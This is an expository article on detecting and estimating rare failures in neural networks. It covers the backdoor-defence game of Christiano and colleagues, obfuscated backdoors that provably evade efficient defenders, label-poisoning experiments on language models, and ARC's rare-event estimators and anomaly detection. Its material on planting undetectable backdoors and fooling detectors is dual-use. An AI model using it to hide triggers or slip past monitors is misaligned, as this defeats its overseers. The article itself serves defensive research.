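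Linear predictors are much easier to check. Let the output be a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and let each input xᵢ range from lᵢ to uᵢ. The term wᵢxᵢ is largest at uᵢ if wᵢ is positive and at lᵢ if it is negative. Each input appears in only one term, so all the terms can reach their maximum together, and

$$\max_x\Big(b+\sum_i w_i x_i\Big) = b+\sum_i \max(w_i l_i,\ w_i u_i).$$

If the output is 1 + 2x₁ − 3x₂ and both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the maximum is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. For 100 inputs, this calculation takes a few hundred steps, even though the box of possible inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ corners.

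Even a linear predictor can have a rare failure. For example, a score that counts matches with the 40-bit code exceeds 39 only when all 40 bits match. But the formula finds such a failure immediately for any weights, so linear predictors have a fast and exact checker.

However, linear predictors can represent very little. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on, and all four combinations are equally likely. The best linear predictor ignores both switches and always outputs 50%, for a Brier score of 0.25. A network with two hidden units can get every case right, but exactly checking a network with a couple of layers of such units is already NP-complete.

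### Impossible checkers and slow ones

In 1953 Henry Rice proved that if programs may run for any length of time, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its input–output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

No program can check every predictor for failures. For any program P, we can build a predictor that reads its question as a number x, runs P for x steps, and then answers correctly if P is still running and wrongly if P has stopped. This predictor always returns an answer, and it fails on some question exactly when P eventually stops. A checker that worked for all such predictors could therefore tell which programs eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

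The argument works only if questions can be arbitrarily long. A network that takes 100-bit questions can be asked only 2¹⁰⁰ different ones, so a checker with a specification can check every answer and will eventually finish. Rice's theorem becomes relevant if the network is part of a system that can keep running and writing to memory without limit, but a fixed limit on steps and input length makes exhaustive checking possible again.

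Even harder questions remain decidable under such limits. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) considers whether some modification of limited size would stop a system from leaking information on any input of limited length, while preserving a list of harmless outputs. This problem is in Σ₂ᴾ, as is finding a trigger that works on every input. Rice's theorem also doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is correct.

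Without a specification, the checker has to judge from the network alone whether something is wrong with it. This can be impossible even with unlimited computation, because the failures that Bogdanov and colleagues plant leave the weights with almost the same distribution as those of a network with no planted failure.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

The checker has an easier task if it only has to judge questions one at a time, as people ask them. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study this version as a game in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*. Let F be the set of all predictors that an architecture can express.

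1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of questions and an original predictor f from F.
2. Chance draws a question x*, the trigger, from D.
3. The attacker chooses an altered predictor f* from F. It must answer x* differently from f, and it may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of the questions that D produces.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a new random question, or f* with x*. The defender can read the predictor's full description and see its answers to random questions from D.
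5. The defender accepts or rejects. Accepting wins if the predictor is f, and rejecting wins if it is f*. The defender also wins if the attacker's f* breaks the rules.

The set F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. Guessing wins half the time. In the running example, f would be the good predictor, and f* would be the same predictor with its answers reversed whenever 40 bits of the input match those of x*, so ε would be 2⁻⁴⁰.

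The guarantee is worst-case over D, f and f*, but only average-case over the trigger, because an attacker who knew the trigger in advance could make the original and altered predictors indistinguishable. Suppose each predictor in F answers "yes" to exactly one question. An attacker who saw x* before choosing f could pick an f that answers "yes" only to x*, and an f* that answers "yes" only to some other random question. However the coin landed, the defender would receive a predictor that answers "yes" to one random question, together with an unrelated random question.

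Under the actual rules, the attacker must choose f first. In almost every case, the attacker can then change the answer for x* only by moving the "yes" there, so the defender can nearly always win by rejecting whenever the answer is "yes".

The game defines a failure as a departure from f. If f itself gives a false answer, accepting it still counts as a win.

### When the defender can win

| Set of predictors F | Defender's computation | Defendable? | Unproven assumptions |
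|---|---|---|---|
| Any, with VC dimension d | Unlimited | If ε is small compared with 1/d | None |
| Efficiently learnable | Polynomial | Yes, for small enough ε | None |
| Decision trees of polynomial size, uniform questions | One run of the tree | Yes, for small enough ε | None |
| Circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth | Polynomial | Unknown | – |
| Circuits of polynomial size | Polynomial | No | One-way functions and obfuscation |

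The VC dimension d, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of questions for which F contains a predictor for every possible pattern of yes/no answers. For a neural network, it is at most polynomial in the number of parameters. With unlimited computation, the best confidence C that a defender can guarantee satisfies

$$\max\!\left(\tfrac12,\ 1-15\,d\,\varepsilon\right) \ \le\ C\ \le\ \max\!\left(\tfrac12,\ 1-\tfrac12(d-1)\,\varepsilon\right).$$

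For ε = 2⁻⁴⁰, the defender can win at least 98.6% of the time when d is a billion, but no defender can guarantee winning more than 55% of the time when d is a trillion.

The upper limit comes from an attacker who uses d questions on which every pattern of answers is possible. The attacker picks a pattern at random and reverses one answer. The new pattern is just as random as the old one, so the defender cannot tell which answer was reversed.

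The defender can reach the lower limit by retraining. It collects the received predictor's answers to about 1/(5ε) random questions, then uses a learning algorithm to predict the answer to the question under suspicion. Because f and f* differ so rarely, a sample of this size has at most a one in five chance of containing any question where they disagree. Most samples are therefore the same as if they came from f, and a good learner will predict f's answer. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and rejects if the vote differs from the predictor's answer.

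For ε = 2⁻⁴⁰, each vote needs 220 billion examples, and a thousand votes would be reasonable. The learning algorithm in the proof also takes exponential time. But if an efficient algorithm can learn every predictor in F from random examples drawn from any distribution, the defender can use it instead. This is how Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient learnability implies efficient defence.

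The reverse doesn't hold in general. In one counterexample, each predictor gives random answers and may have one special exception written into its description. No efficient algorithm can learn these predictors, but a defender can read the description to check whether a question is the exception. The proof uses a shared source of random answers that all programs can consult. It is a conjecture that such an example also exists for programs without this source.

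Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is easier than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the question at a time, and the bit's value leads either to another check or to a final "yes" or "no", called a leaf. The defence is to reject any question that reaches its leaf only after a very large number of checks.

Suppose the original tree reads k different bits of x* before reaching a leaf, and the altered tree reads k*. Every question that agrees with x* on all of those bits reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on it too. If all questions are equally likely, these questions make up at least a fraction 2^−(k+k*) of the total, and that fraction can't exceed ε. With ε = 2⁻⁴⁰, k + k* is at least 40.

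Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves. A random question reaches a given leaf at depth 17 or more with probability below 1 in 100,000, so the chance that it reaches any of these leaves is below 1%. The original tree therefore almost always answers x* within 16 checks, and in those cases the altered tree must use at least 24. A defender who rejects every question that takes 17 or more checks catches the altered tree at least 99% of the time and rejects fewer than 1% of innocent questions. The defender needs only one run of the tree and no examples.

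Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic, because it uses the way the predictor reached its answer. A similar defence for logic formulas would look for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs. But Thomas Read found a formula that differs from a simple one on only one question, even though each of its gates receives every combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time on random questions. Each step therefore looks ordinary even when the answer is wrong. A defender might still succeed by first rewriting the formula in a simpler form.

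### Circuits that hide the change

No efficient defence exists for general circuits of polynomial size if one-way functions exist and an efficient program can obfuscate circuits. Obfuscating a circuit means rewriting it so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two circuits of the same size and behaviour it came from. In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed such a program from well-studied assumptions.

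The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose answers look like coin tosses to anyone without its key. The key can be "punctured" at a chosen question x*. Someone with the punctured key can compute every other answer, but the answer to x* still looks like a coin toss. The original predictor f is an obfuscated copy of the function with its full key. The altered predictor f* is an obfuscated circuit containing the punctured key and the wrong answer to x*.

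The proof connects f to f* through a third circuit, which contains the punctured key and the correct answer to x*. This circuit behaves exactly like f, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from f* only in one stored bit, which looks random in both circuits to anyone without the full key. An efficient defender who has the whole circuit and the question f* gets wrong can therefore do only negligibly better than guessing whether the circuit is f or f*.

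ReLU units can imitate logic gates. For inputs of 0 or 1, ReLU(a + b − 1) is "a and b", and 1 − a is "not a". If an architecture is large and deep enough to imitate all circuits of polynomial size, the result rules out an efficient checker that works for every setting of its weights. The result doesn't show that trained networks are hard to check, since ordinary training is very unlikely to produce an obfuscated pseudorandom function. Christiano and colleagues think it more plausible that trained networks are obscure in a looser sense, which may still make practical checkers fail.

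Later work gets around the impossibility by changing what the defender has to do or what help is available. Goldwasser, Shafer and Vafa (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, remove failures without detecting them, by using a known structure in the correct answers. The simplest example is a correct answer c(x) that is the parity of some fixed set of bits, meaning "yes" if an odd number of them are 1. For any random string r,

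$$c(x) = c(x\oplus r)\oplus c(r),$$

where ⊕ adds bits and drops the carry. Instead of asking the network about x, the defender asks about x ⊕ r and about r, and combines the answers. Each of these is a uniformly random question, so a network that fails on 2⁻⁴⁰ of questions gives a wrong combined answer with probability at most 2⁻³⁹, even if x contains the code. This turns an average-case guarantee into a worst-case one.

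Goldwasser and colleagues extend the approach to answers that are close to such simple functions. They also have a more demanding method that repairs the whole network when the correct answers are roughly a combination of a limited number of parities. Neither method needs access to the weights, but both need the correct answers to have the right structure, and there is little reason to expect this of questions about reactors or elections.

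*Safe distillation with a powerful untrusted AI* takes another approach, which gives the defender such an AI as an assistant. People want to replace a trusted model with an AI-supplied copy that may fail. The defender considers a huge set of small circuits, almost all of which agree with the trusted model on a typical question. If more than 99% of them agree with the copy's answer, the answer is acceptable, and if fewer than 1% do, it isn't. The defender can't count the agreeing circuits efficiently, but the AI can prove which case holds, using Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser's protocol for proving the approximate size of a set.

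This works for all circuits of a fixed polynomial size. The commenter frisby points out that both models can be any small circuits, but the trigger must still be random. The AI also has to produce a proof for every question people ask, which may be more work than answering it.

### What would have to be known about training

A guarantee about training would bound the probability that training produces a network with a failure. Proving one would require knowing which predictors gradient descent reaches from random starting weights on the given data, and how those predictors answer questions unlike the data. Both are known for a linear predictor trained to minimise squared error, because with enough varied examples it has a single best set of weights, given by a formula. Nobody has a comparable description for deep networks.

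Experiments can't easily fill the gap. If someone trained 300 networks independently and none had a failure, the rule of three would bound the probability of a failure at 1%. But they would need the missing checker to know that none of the 300 had a failure.

The defence game was meant to help with this problem. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares the altered predictor to a system that behaves well in training so that it can behave uncooperatively later. The comparison doesn't hold for the random trigger, because training doesn't place failures at random. They depend on the architecture and the data, so a defender who retrains the network may get the same failure in every vote. KataGo's weakness to rings reappeared in a network with a different architecture, which shows how this could happen.

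But people who train a network know more than the defender in the game does. In the circuit construction, anyone with the original key could compute the right answer to x* and see that the circuit's answer had changed. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to study games in which the defender learns how the predictor was made, which might include watching its training.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a limit on which failures can enter a network through training data. Kaneko considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels on examples. If training produces a network that fails under the attacker's secret condition, the training procedure has learned that condition from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could rerun the procedure and learn it too. So a condition that no efficient method can learn can't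 get into a network through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In one version the secret condition was that the number in a certain position was at least 512. In the other, it depended on a randomly weighted sum of all 16 numbers, which is very hard to learn.

| Secret condition | Attacker's accuracy on new lists | Defender's accuracy on new lists |
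|---|---|---|
| One number | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the weighted sum, the attacked models got 82–87% of their training examples right but did no better than chance on new lists, so they had memorised the examples without learning the condition.

Both conditions held for half of all lists, so the experiment doesn't test rare failures. A defender with no examples of the 40-bit code can't learn it, even though it would be easy to learn with examples. In another experiment, the defender had to find examples by searching the attacked model for combinations of up to ten secret phrases. This worked well for one or two phrases, took roughly three times as many examples for three to eight, and usually failed for ten. The theorem also requires inputs to have the same distribution in training and later use, so it doesn't cover failures that appear when the questions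 change.

*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) gives a different guarantee against poisoned data. Suppose a learner can minimise its worst-case error over a set of possible triggers, and the VC dimension of that error is finite. With enough examples, the learner can then either train a classifier that resists every trigger in the set or reject the data as corrupted. It has to know the set beforehand.

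### Architectures that are easier to check

Designers can also restrict the architecture to make checking easy, but this rules out some good predictors along with the bad ones. The loss of accuracy depends on the task.

In a monotone network, raising an input never lowers the output. As Wurm notes, checking whether an arbitrary ReLU network is monotone is co-NP-complete, but designers can guarantee monotonicity by allowing only positive or zero weights between units. The largest output over a box of inputs is then at the corner where every input is highest, so running the network once at that corner finds it.

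Requiring a predictor to be monotone doesn't reduce its accuracy if the truth is monotone too, as when a car's stopping distance rises with its speed. But suppose a machine is in danger when its temperature is low or high and safe when it is medium, and all three are equally likely. The best monotone predictor gives danger probabilities of 50%, 50% and 100% for low, medium and high temperatures. Its average Brier score is 0.17, while an unrestricted predictor could score a perfect 0.

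Small decision trees are also easy to check, because a program can list all the leaves, but they do very badly on parity. Seeing 19 of 20 random bits gives no information about their parity, so a leaf can do better than chance only if the tree has read all 20 on the way to it. A tree with 1,000 leaves can do this for at most 0.1% of questions, which limits its accuracy to about 50.05%. Small ReLU networks are similarly easy to check, since 20 units have only about a million on/off combinations.

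A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. Suppose every input lies between 0 and 1, and the output can't change by more than the largest change in any input. Testing every combination of the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 puts every possible question within 0.1 of a tested one, so the output is known everywhere to within 0.1. This takes 125 tests with three inputs, 9.8 million with ten, and about 8 × 10⁶⁹ with 100.

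For questions made of bits, such a bound also makes rare failures more common. Suppose flipping one bit can change the output by at most 0.1, and a predictor outputs 1 instead of 0 on questions with the 40-bit code. It must then output at least 0.6 on questions that differ from these in up to four bits of the code. If the correct output for those questions is also 0, the failure rate rises from 2⁻⁴⁰ (about 1 in a trillion) to at least 1 in 11 million, and testers can follow the rising output towards the code.

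The same bound prevents the predictor from giving good answers when a single bit matters. Two questions might differ only in the sign bit of a temperature, with "yes" correct for 20 degrees above freezing and "no" correct for 20 below. The predictor's probabilities of "yes" can differ by at most 10 percentage points, so it must be off by at least 45 points on one of the two questions.

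## Estimating rare failures from a network's weights

Restricting a network's architecture makes the network easier to check but also rules out good predictors. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) would rather leave the architecture unrestricted and do without proof. It is looking for ways to estimate how often a network fails by reasoning from its weights, even if the failures are too rare to appear in any test.

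Let M be the network, D a distribution of questions, and C a detector that outputs 1 if an answer is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The quantity to estimate is

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[C(M(x))=1\big].$$

A developer with a good estimate could train the network to lower it, while searching for distributions that raise it. Random sampling is too slow for this when catastrophes are rare. In ARC's illustration, the detector outputs 1 only if three conditions all hold. Each holds for one question in a million, and the three are independent, so the probability of a catastrophe is (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸ questions to see a single case. Estimating each condition separately takes about a million questions, or 3 million in all. (This gives only a rough figure, because a million questions have a 37% chance of missing a one-in-a-million condition. With 100 million questions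 per condition, the product would typically be within 20% of the truth, for a total still three billion times smaller than 10¹⁸.)

The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If the second and third hold whenever the first does, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. Finding out whether the conditions are connected requires studying the structure of the network and the detector.

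The probability of a rare output can be easy to estimate even when an input that produces it is too hard to find. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a particular hash, but the hash is a 256-bit string that looks random, and treating it as random gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

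In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton applies this to the model that misbehaves when its input indicates that the year is 2032. Testers who can't write a convincing newspaper from 2032 can randomise the details they don't know, such as the president's name. If three units in the network each respond to one detail, an estimator could estimate the chance that all three activate together without producing a newspaper that activates them.

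### The presumption of independence

A heuristic argument estimates a number using approximations that may be unproved. The most important is the presumption of independence, which treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. A better argument can always overturn a heuristic argument, but not a valid proof.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) takes examples from number theory, including twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, there would be about 6,200 twin pairs below a million. But if n is an odd prime, n + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. On the other hand, n not being a multiple of 3 lowers the chance that n + 2 isn't one either from 2/3 to 1/2.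 Correcting for every prime in this way multiplies the estimate by about 1.32, which gives 8,250 pairs. The true number is 8,169, although nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes.

Correlations in a circuit often come from shared inputs. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 when "x₁ and x₂" and "x₂ and x₃" are both true, and each input is a fair coin toss. An estimator that only passes averages from gate to gate assigns each half a probability of 1/4 and multiplies them to get 1/16 for the whole circuit. The true probability is 1/8, because both halves use x₂. The estimate can be corrected with an explanation that identifies the shared input.

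### Estimating without extrapolating

ARC wants its estimators to be "mechanistic". It has no formal definition of the word, but the main rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, and a simple heuristic argument suggests that its average output is 0. An estimator then runs the network on 100 inputs, and it returns 1 every time. A sampling estimator would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further explanation would say

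$$\frac{100}{2^n},$$

because it knows the outputs for those 100 inputs and has no reason to think that they say anything about the rest. For n = 100, this is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹.

If the network always returns 1, this estimate is far off. ARC believes that there would then be a short explanation of why it does, and that the estimator should return 1 only after receiving that explanation. The rule seems perverse here, but it prevents the opposite mistake with the 40-bit code. After a million correct answers, a sampling estimator puts the failure rate near zero because it extrapolates from those questions to the rest. A mechanistic estimator has to account for the unit that detects the code.

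A mechanistic estimator may still choose at random which inputs to check. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates this with the share of whole numbers up to 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors. The heuristic estimate is one half. Suppose someone checks a million of these numbers at random and finds that 50.05% of them do. Sampling gives an estimate of 50.05%, but a mechanistic estimator corrects its guess only for the million numbers it has checked, which moves it to 50.00005%. If the heuristic argument is right, the mechanistic estimate is better, because chance alone produces a deviation of at least 0.05 percentage points in about a third of samples this size.

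### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC proposed a standard for such estimators, the matching sampling principle. Its first version said that for every architecture M there is an estimator G such that, for every setting θ of the weights, there is a short explanation π (at most a constant number of times as long as θ) such that, for every tolerance ε > 0:

- G is mechanistic.
- G takes at most a constant times as long as running the network 1/ε² times.
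- G's squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output over random inputs.

The time and error limits are what sampling achieves with 1/ε² random inputs, so a tolerance ε of 0.01 corresponds to 10,000 runs. One estimator has to work for every setting of the weights, but each setting can have its own explanation. The explanation is a string of bits that the estimator reads, and people may find it as hard to understand as the network.

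This version fails because the explanation can simply contain the answer. The average output is a single number, and a few dozen bits are enough to write it down accurately. ARC's repair is to give the network a second input, the context c. For instance, c might specify the town that a question about floods refers to, and x the remaining details. The explanation has to be ready before anyone draws c, and the estimator must then estimate the average over x for that context. The error condition becomes

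$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \ \le\ \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

If c has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ averages to estimate. A short explanation can't list them all, so it has to describe something about how the network works. The condition covers only the average context because c could be a program that the network runs, and the explanation can't describe every possible program.

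ARC believes the principle because sampling picks inputs at random, while an estimator that uses the circuit's structure can choose what to check. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, although a simple argument suggests 50%. About 10,000 samples are enough to detect the difference. If an explanation shows that only the first ten bits affect the output, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer. If it had time for only 512 checks, it would count half of the remaining combinations as outputting 1. Its typical error would then be about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. The advantage is small here because the outputs for the 1,024 combinations have no further pattern to use. Because such cases exist, ARC aims only to match sampling in general.

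Matching the accuracy of sampling isn't enough for estimating rare failures. Suppose the failure rate is 10⁻¹² and the budget is a million runs. The variance is also about 10⁻¹², so the condition allows a typical error of 10⁻⁹, a thousand times the failure rate. An estimator that returned zero for this network would easily meet the condition. ARC hopes that a method which matches sampling for every setting of the weights will do far better on trained networks, because they have so much structure, but the principle doesn't imply that it will.

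The principle also has versions that cover different sets of weights:

| Version | Weights | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case | Drawn at random | None needed |
| "Train and explain" | Whatever a training procedure produces | An algorithm builds it during training |
| Worst-case | Any setting | It exists, but perhaps nobody can find it |

The average-case version requires low error only on average over random networks, so it allows an estimator to fail badly on unusual ones. The worst-case version covers every network, including one that an opponent designed. Even that version concerns only the average over x, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is right.

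### Early tests on language models

Wu and Hilton's 2024 experiments used three small language models, with one, two and four layers. A "failure" was a model choosing one particular token as its next word. They ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight distributions and selected up to 256 tokens whose true probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method then had to estimate these probabilities with roughly 65,000 runs, so plain sampling would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

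Importance sampling looks for inputs that make the token more likely, samples mostly from those, and corrects for having favoured them. Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, can estimate the token's probability without finding an input that produces it. It records the network's last internal state for 65,536 inputs and splits each state into two uncorrelated parts. It then assumes the parts are independent and combines every first part with every second part, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial states. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the token, and a sorting trick avoids checking them one by one.

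The table gives each method's average loss. The loss is 0 for an exact estimate, 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, and 6.7 for one ten times too low.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, one token position at a time | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, whole inputs | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

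Importance sampling did best, even though it would be useless against a condition based on a one-way function. Quadratic logit decomposition's advantage over a constant guess was about 40% smaller for four-layer models than for one-layer models. More samples improved the decomposition method only up to a point, which Wu and Hilton attribute to a poor independence assumption. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the same criticism, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, if a is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then a and a² are uncorrelated, even though a determines a².

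### Random networks

ARC then turned to simpler networks for which it could prove more. In 2025 it reported a method for estimating how often all the outputs of a single random layer are zero, and a proof sketch for deeper random networks. The full proof is in a paper by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer.)

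Their method, cumulant propagation, summarises the distribution of the inputs in a few numbers and works out the corresponding numbers for each layer in turn. Take the two-unit network

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),$$

and let x₁ and x₂ be independent and follow standard bell curves. Then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each follow a bell curve with variance 2. The average of ReLU over such a curve is 1/√π, or about 0.564, so the average of y is exactly 2/√π, or 1.128. A sampler would need about 13,600 inputs for a typical error of 0.01.

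Deeper layers require approximations, because the output of a ReLU unit doesn't follow a bell curve. In a wide network, each unit in the next layer adds up many such outputs, and the sum again approximately follows a bell curve. The method tracks the means, variances and correlations. For more accuracy, it also tracks higher cumulants, which measure departures from a bell curve. If it tracks cumulants up to order K in a network of width n, the mean squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/nᴷ.

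For random networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions in place of ReLU, Wu and colleagues prove that the method matches sampling. They also prove that a faster version needs about n times less computation than sampling if the required error is at most on the order of 1/n. These results hold on average over random weights, but the method estimates a particular network's average output from that network's weights.

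In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, using the same number of arithmetic operations, the faster version's mean squared error was around 1,000 times lower than sampling's with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times lower with four. With eight hidden layers, the faster version became worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. The comparison ignores some overheads that take up most of the running time in the current code.

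Wu and colleagues also tested the method on rare events by estimating how often an output unit's input exceeded 3. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, the method had a relative error below 30% for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000. It still did better than every alternative they tried when the probability was close to 1 in 57 million. Sampling did worse than guessing zero for events with a probability below 1 in 5,695.

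This evidence is much stronger than that from the language-model experiments, but it covers only untrained networks. The estimates can guide training because a computer can calculate how each weight affects them. Wu and colleagues used them to train a small network to imitate a random one, and found this slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this is because the guarantees stop applying once training has changed the weights.

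### Following the training

Training adds structure that an estimator will miss if it treats the weights as random. ARC has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the last set of weights. Realistic networks are much harder because training changes every layer.

Obfuscation makes the general problem even harder, because efficient analysis of an obfuscated network's finished weights may reveal no more than its answers do. The Alignment Research Center hopes to get around this by watching training and recording each piece of structure as it appears. In the obfuscated circuit with a punctured key, for example, an observer who saw the attacker insert the wrong answer wouldn't need to find it afterwards.

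In the more precise "train and explain" version, every training algorithm should have a corresponding explaining algorithm that receives the same random choices, takes at most a constant number of times as long, and produces an explanation good enough to match sampling on average. If explaining took as long as training, it would double the total computation, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe. But this approach wouldn't help anyone who downloads a finished network without a reliable record of its training.

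Nobody knows what the explanations should look like, but one idea is to use compression. A short program containing the rules of some board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed fully describes AlphaZero, a system that learned those games by playing against itself. But running the program means repeating all the training, so the explanation might need a series of longer programs that run faster. ARC researcher Michael Winer says the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into an explanation.

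### Do surprising facts always have reasons?

If a network's failure rate could, for no reason, be far higher than the estimate from a heuristic argument, there would be no explanation to find and the estimate would stay wrong. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore relies on a principle from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that an outrageous coincidence must have an explanation. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which never give two inputs the same output.

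Suppose a reversible circuit turns 3n bits into 3n bits, and no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ such inputs, and a random output ends in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so if the outputs were random, about 2ⁿ of them would end in n zeros. The chance that none would is roughly e^(−2ⁿ), or about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ for n = 10.

The conjecture is that some efficient verifier accepts every circuit with this property when given the right polynomial-length advice. For 99% of random circuits, no advice may make it accept. It may wrongly accept some of the remaining 1%, so its acceptance isn't a proof. A verifier that was never wrong would give short proofs that logic puzzles have no solution, and most complexity theorists doubt that such proofs always exist.

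No proof or refutation of the conjecture seems to have appeared. A refutation would be very hard to find, because it would also prove that P ≠ NP. If P = NP, a verifier could efficiently check the property itself, and the conjecture would be true. This argument assumes that at least 99% of random circuits lack the property. Hilton thinks this very likely, and says that ARC would otherwise have to abandon the conjecture. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* argues that, under a plausible further assumption, a weak form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones.

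The principle allows for some odd things to happen without a reason. As Hilton points out, ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten should happen by luck. A proof of the conjecture would show only that advice exists for circuits of this kind, not that anyone could find explanations for trained networks.

### Real questions and bad answers

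The theorems for random networks assume inputs that follow a bell curve, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of questions people will ask. The Alignment Research Center is willing to learn that distribution from examples. It argues that training has shaped the network to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, while nothing has shaped the world to do either. The argument is reasonable for homework questions but much less so for questions written by opponents, who do try to fool the network. A sample of ordinary questions also gives little information about very rare ones.

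Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution that gives every possible question a nonzero probability. Almost any network would then produce some bad answers by accident, so the definition of a catastrophe would have to be very strict.

That definition also has to be formal, because the estimator needs a detector C. This doesn't require a full theory of good answers. For example, Wu and Hilton suggest defining "the model writes buggy code" as the event that GPT-4 outputs "yes" when asked whether the code has bugs. But the estimate covers only what C detects. If C accepts any image that shows a diamond, even a perfect estimate of C's output gives no information about plans that fake the image.

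ARC hopes to handle this with "mechanistic anomaly detection", which would flag an answer that satisfies the detector for an unusual reason. The vault's cameras usually show a diamond because the diamond is there, so a picture produced in another way would count as an anomaly. Winer writes that nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it has mostly been set aside for now.

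### Estimates compared with certificates

The unit that detects the 40-bit code shows how an estimate can go wrong. For random questions, the number of matching bits has a mean of 20 and a variance of 10, and the unit turns on when that number exceeds 39. An estimator that approximates the distribution with a bell curve puts the chance of this at 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. The true chance is 2⁻⁴⁰, or 9.1 × 10⁻¹³, so the estimate is about 1,000 times too high. Still, the estimate reveals a possible failure that a million random tests would almost certainly miss.

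For the harmless version of the unit, which never turns on, the same estimator gives 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so its estimates for the two versions are similar. An estimator that used the independence of the bits could get both values exactly right.

These errors are safe because they overstate the chance of failure, but the estimate for the three conditions at the start could be a trillion times too low if the conditions tend to occur together and the estimator misses this. A certificate avoids this problem because a checker rejects invalid proofs, whereas ARC's estimators don't have to verify their explanations. Suppose a training procedure tries many random networks and keeps one that, by chance, fails unusually often. An observer can report that the network is unlucky but may have no short proof, so the estimator has to accept the report without one.

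Training a network to lower the estimate adds a further risk, because gradient descent can find weights for which the estimator is wrong instead of making failures rarer. The estimator therefore has to stay accurate on networks that training has selected for low estimates, which is a much stronger requirement than accuracy on random networks.

An estimate can still be useful where a proof is too long or too weak, for instance because the proof has to assume that many small unexplained terms add up in the worst way. But even an exact estimate is an average over the chosen distribution, so unlike a certificate that covers every question, it doesn't protect against an opponent who chooses the questions.
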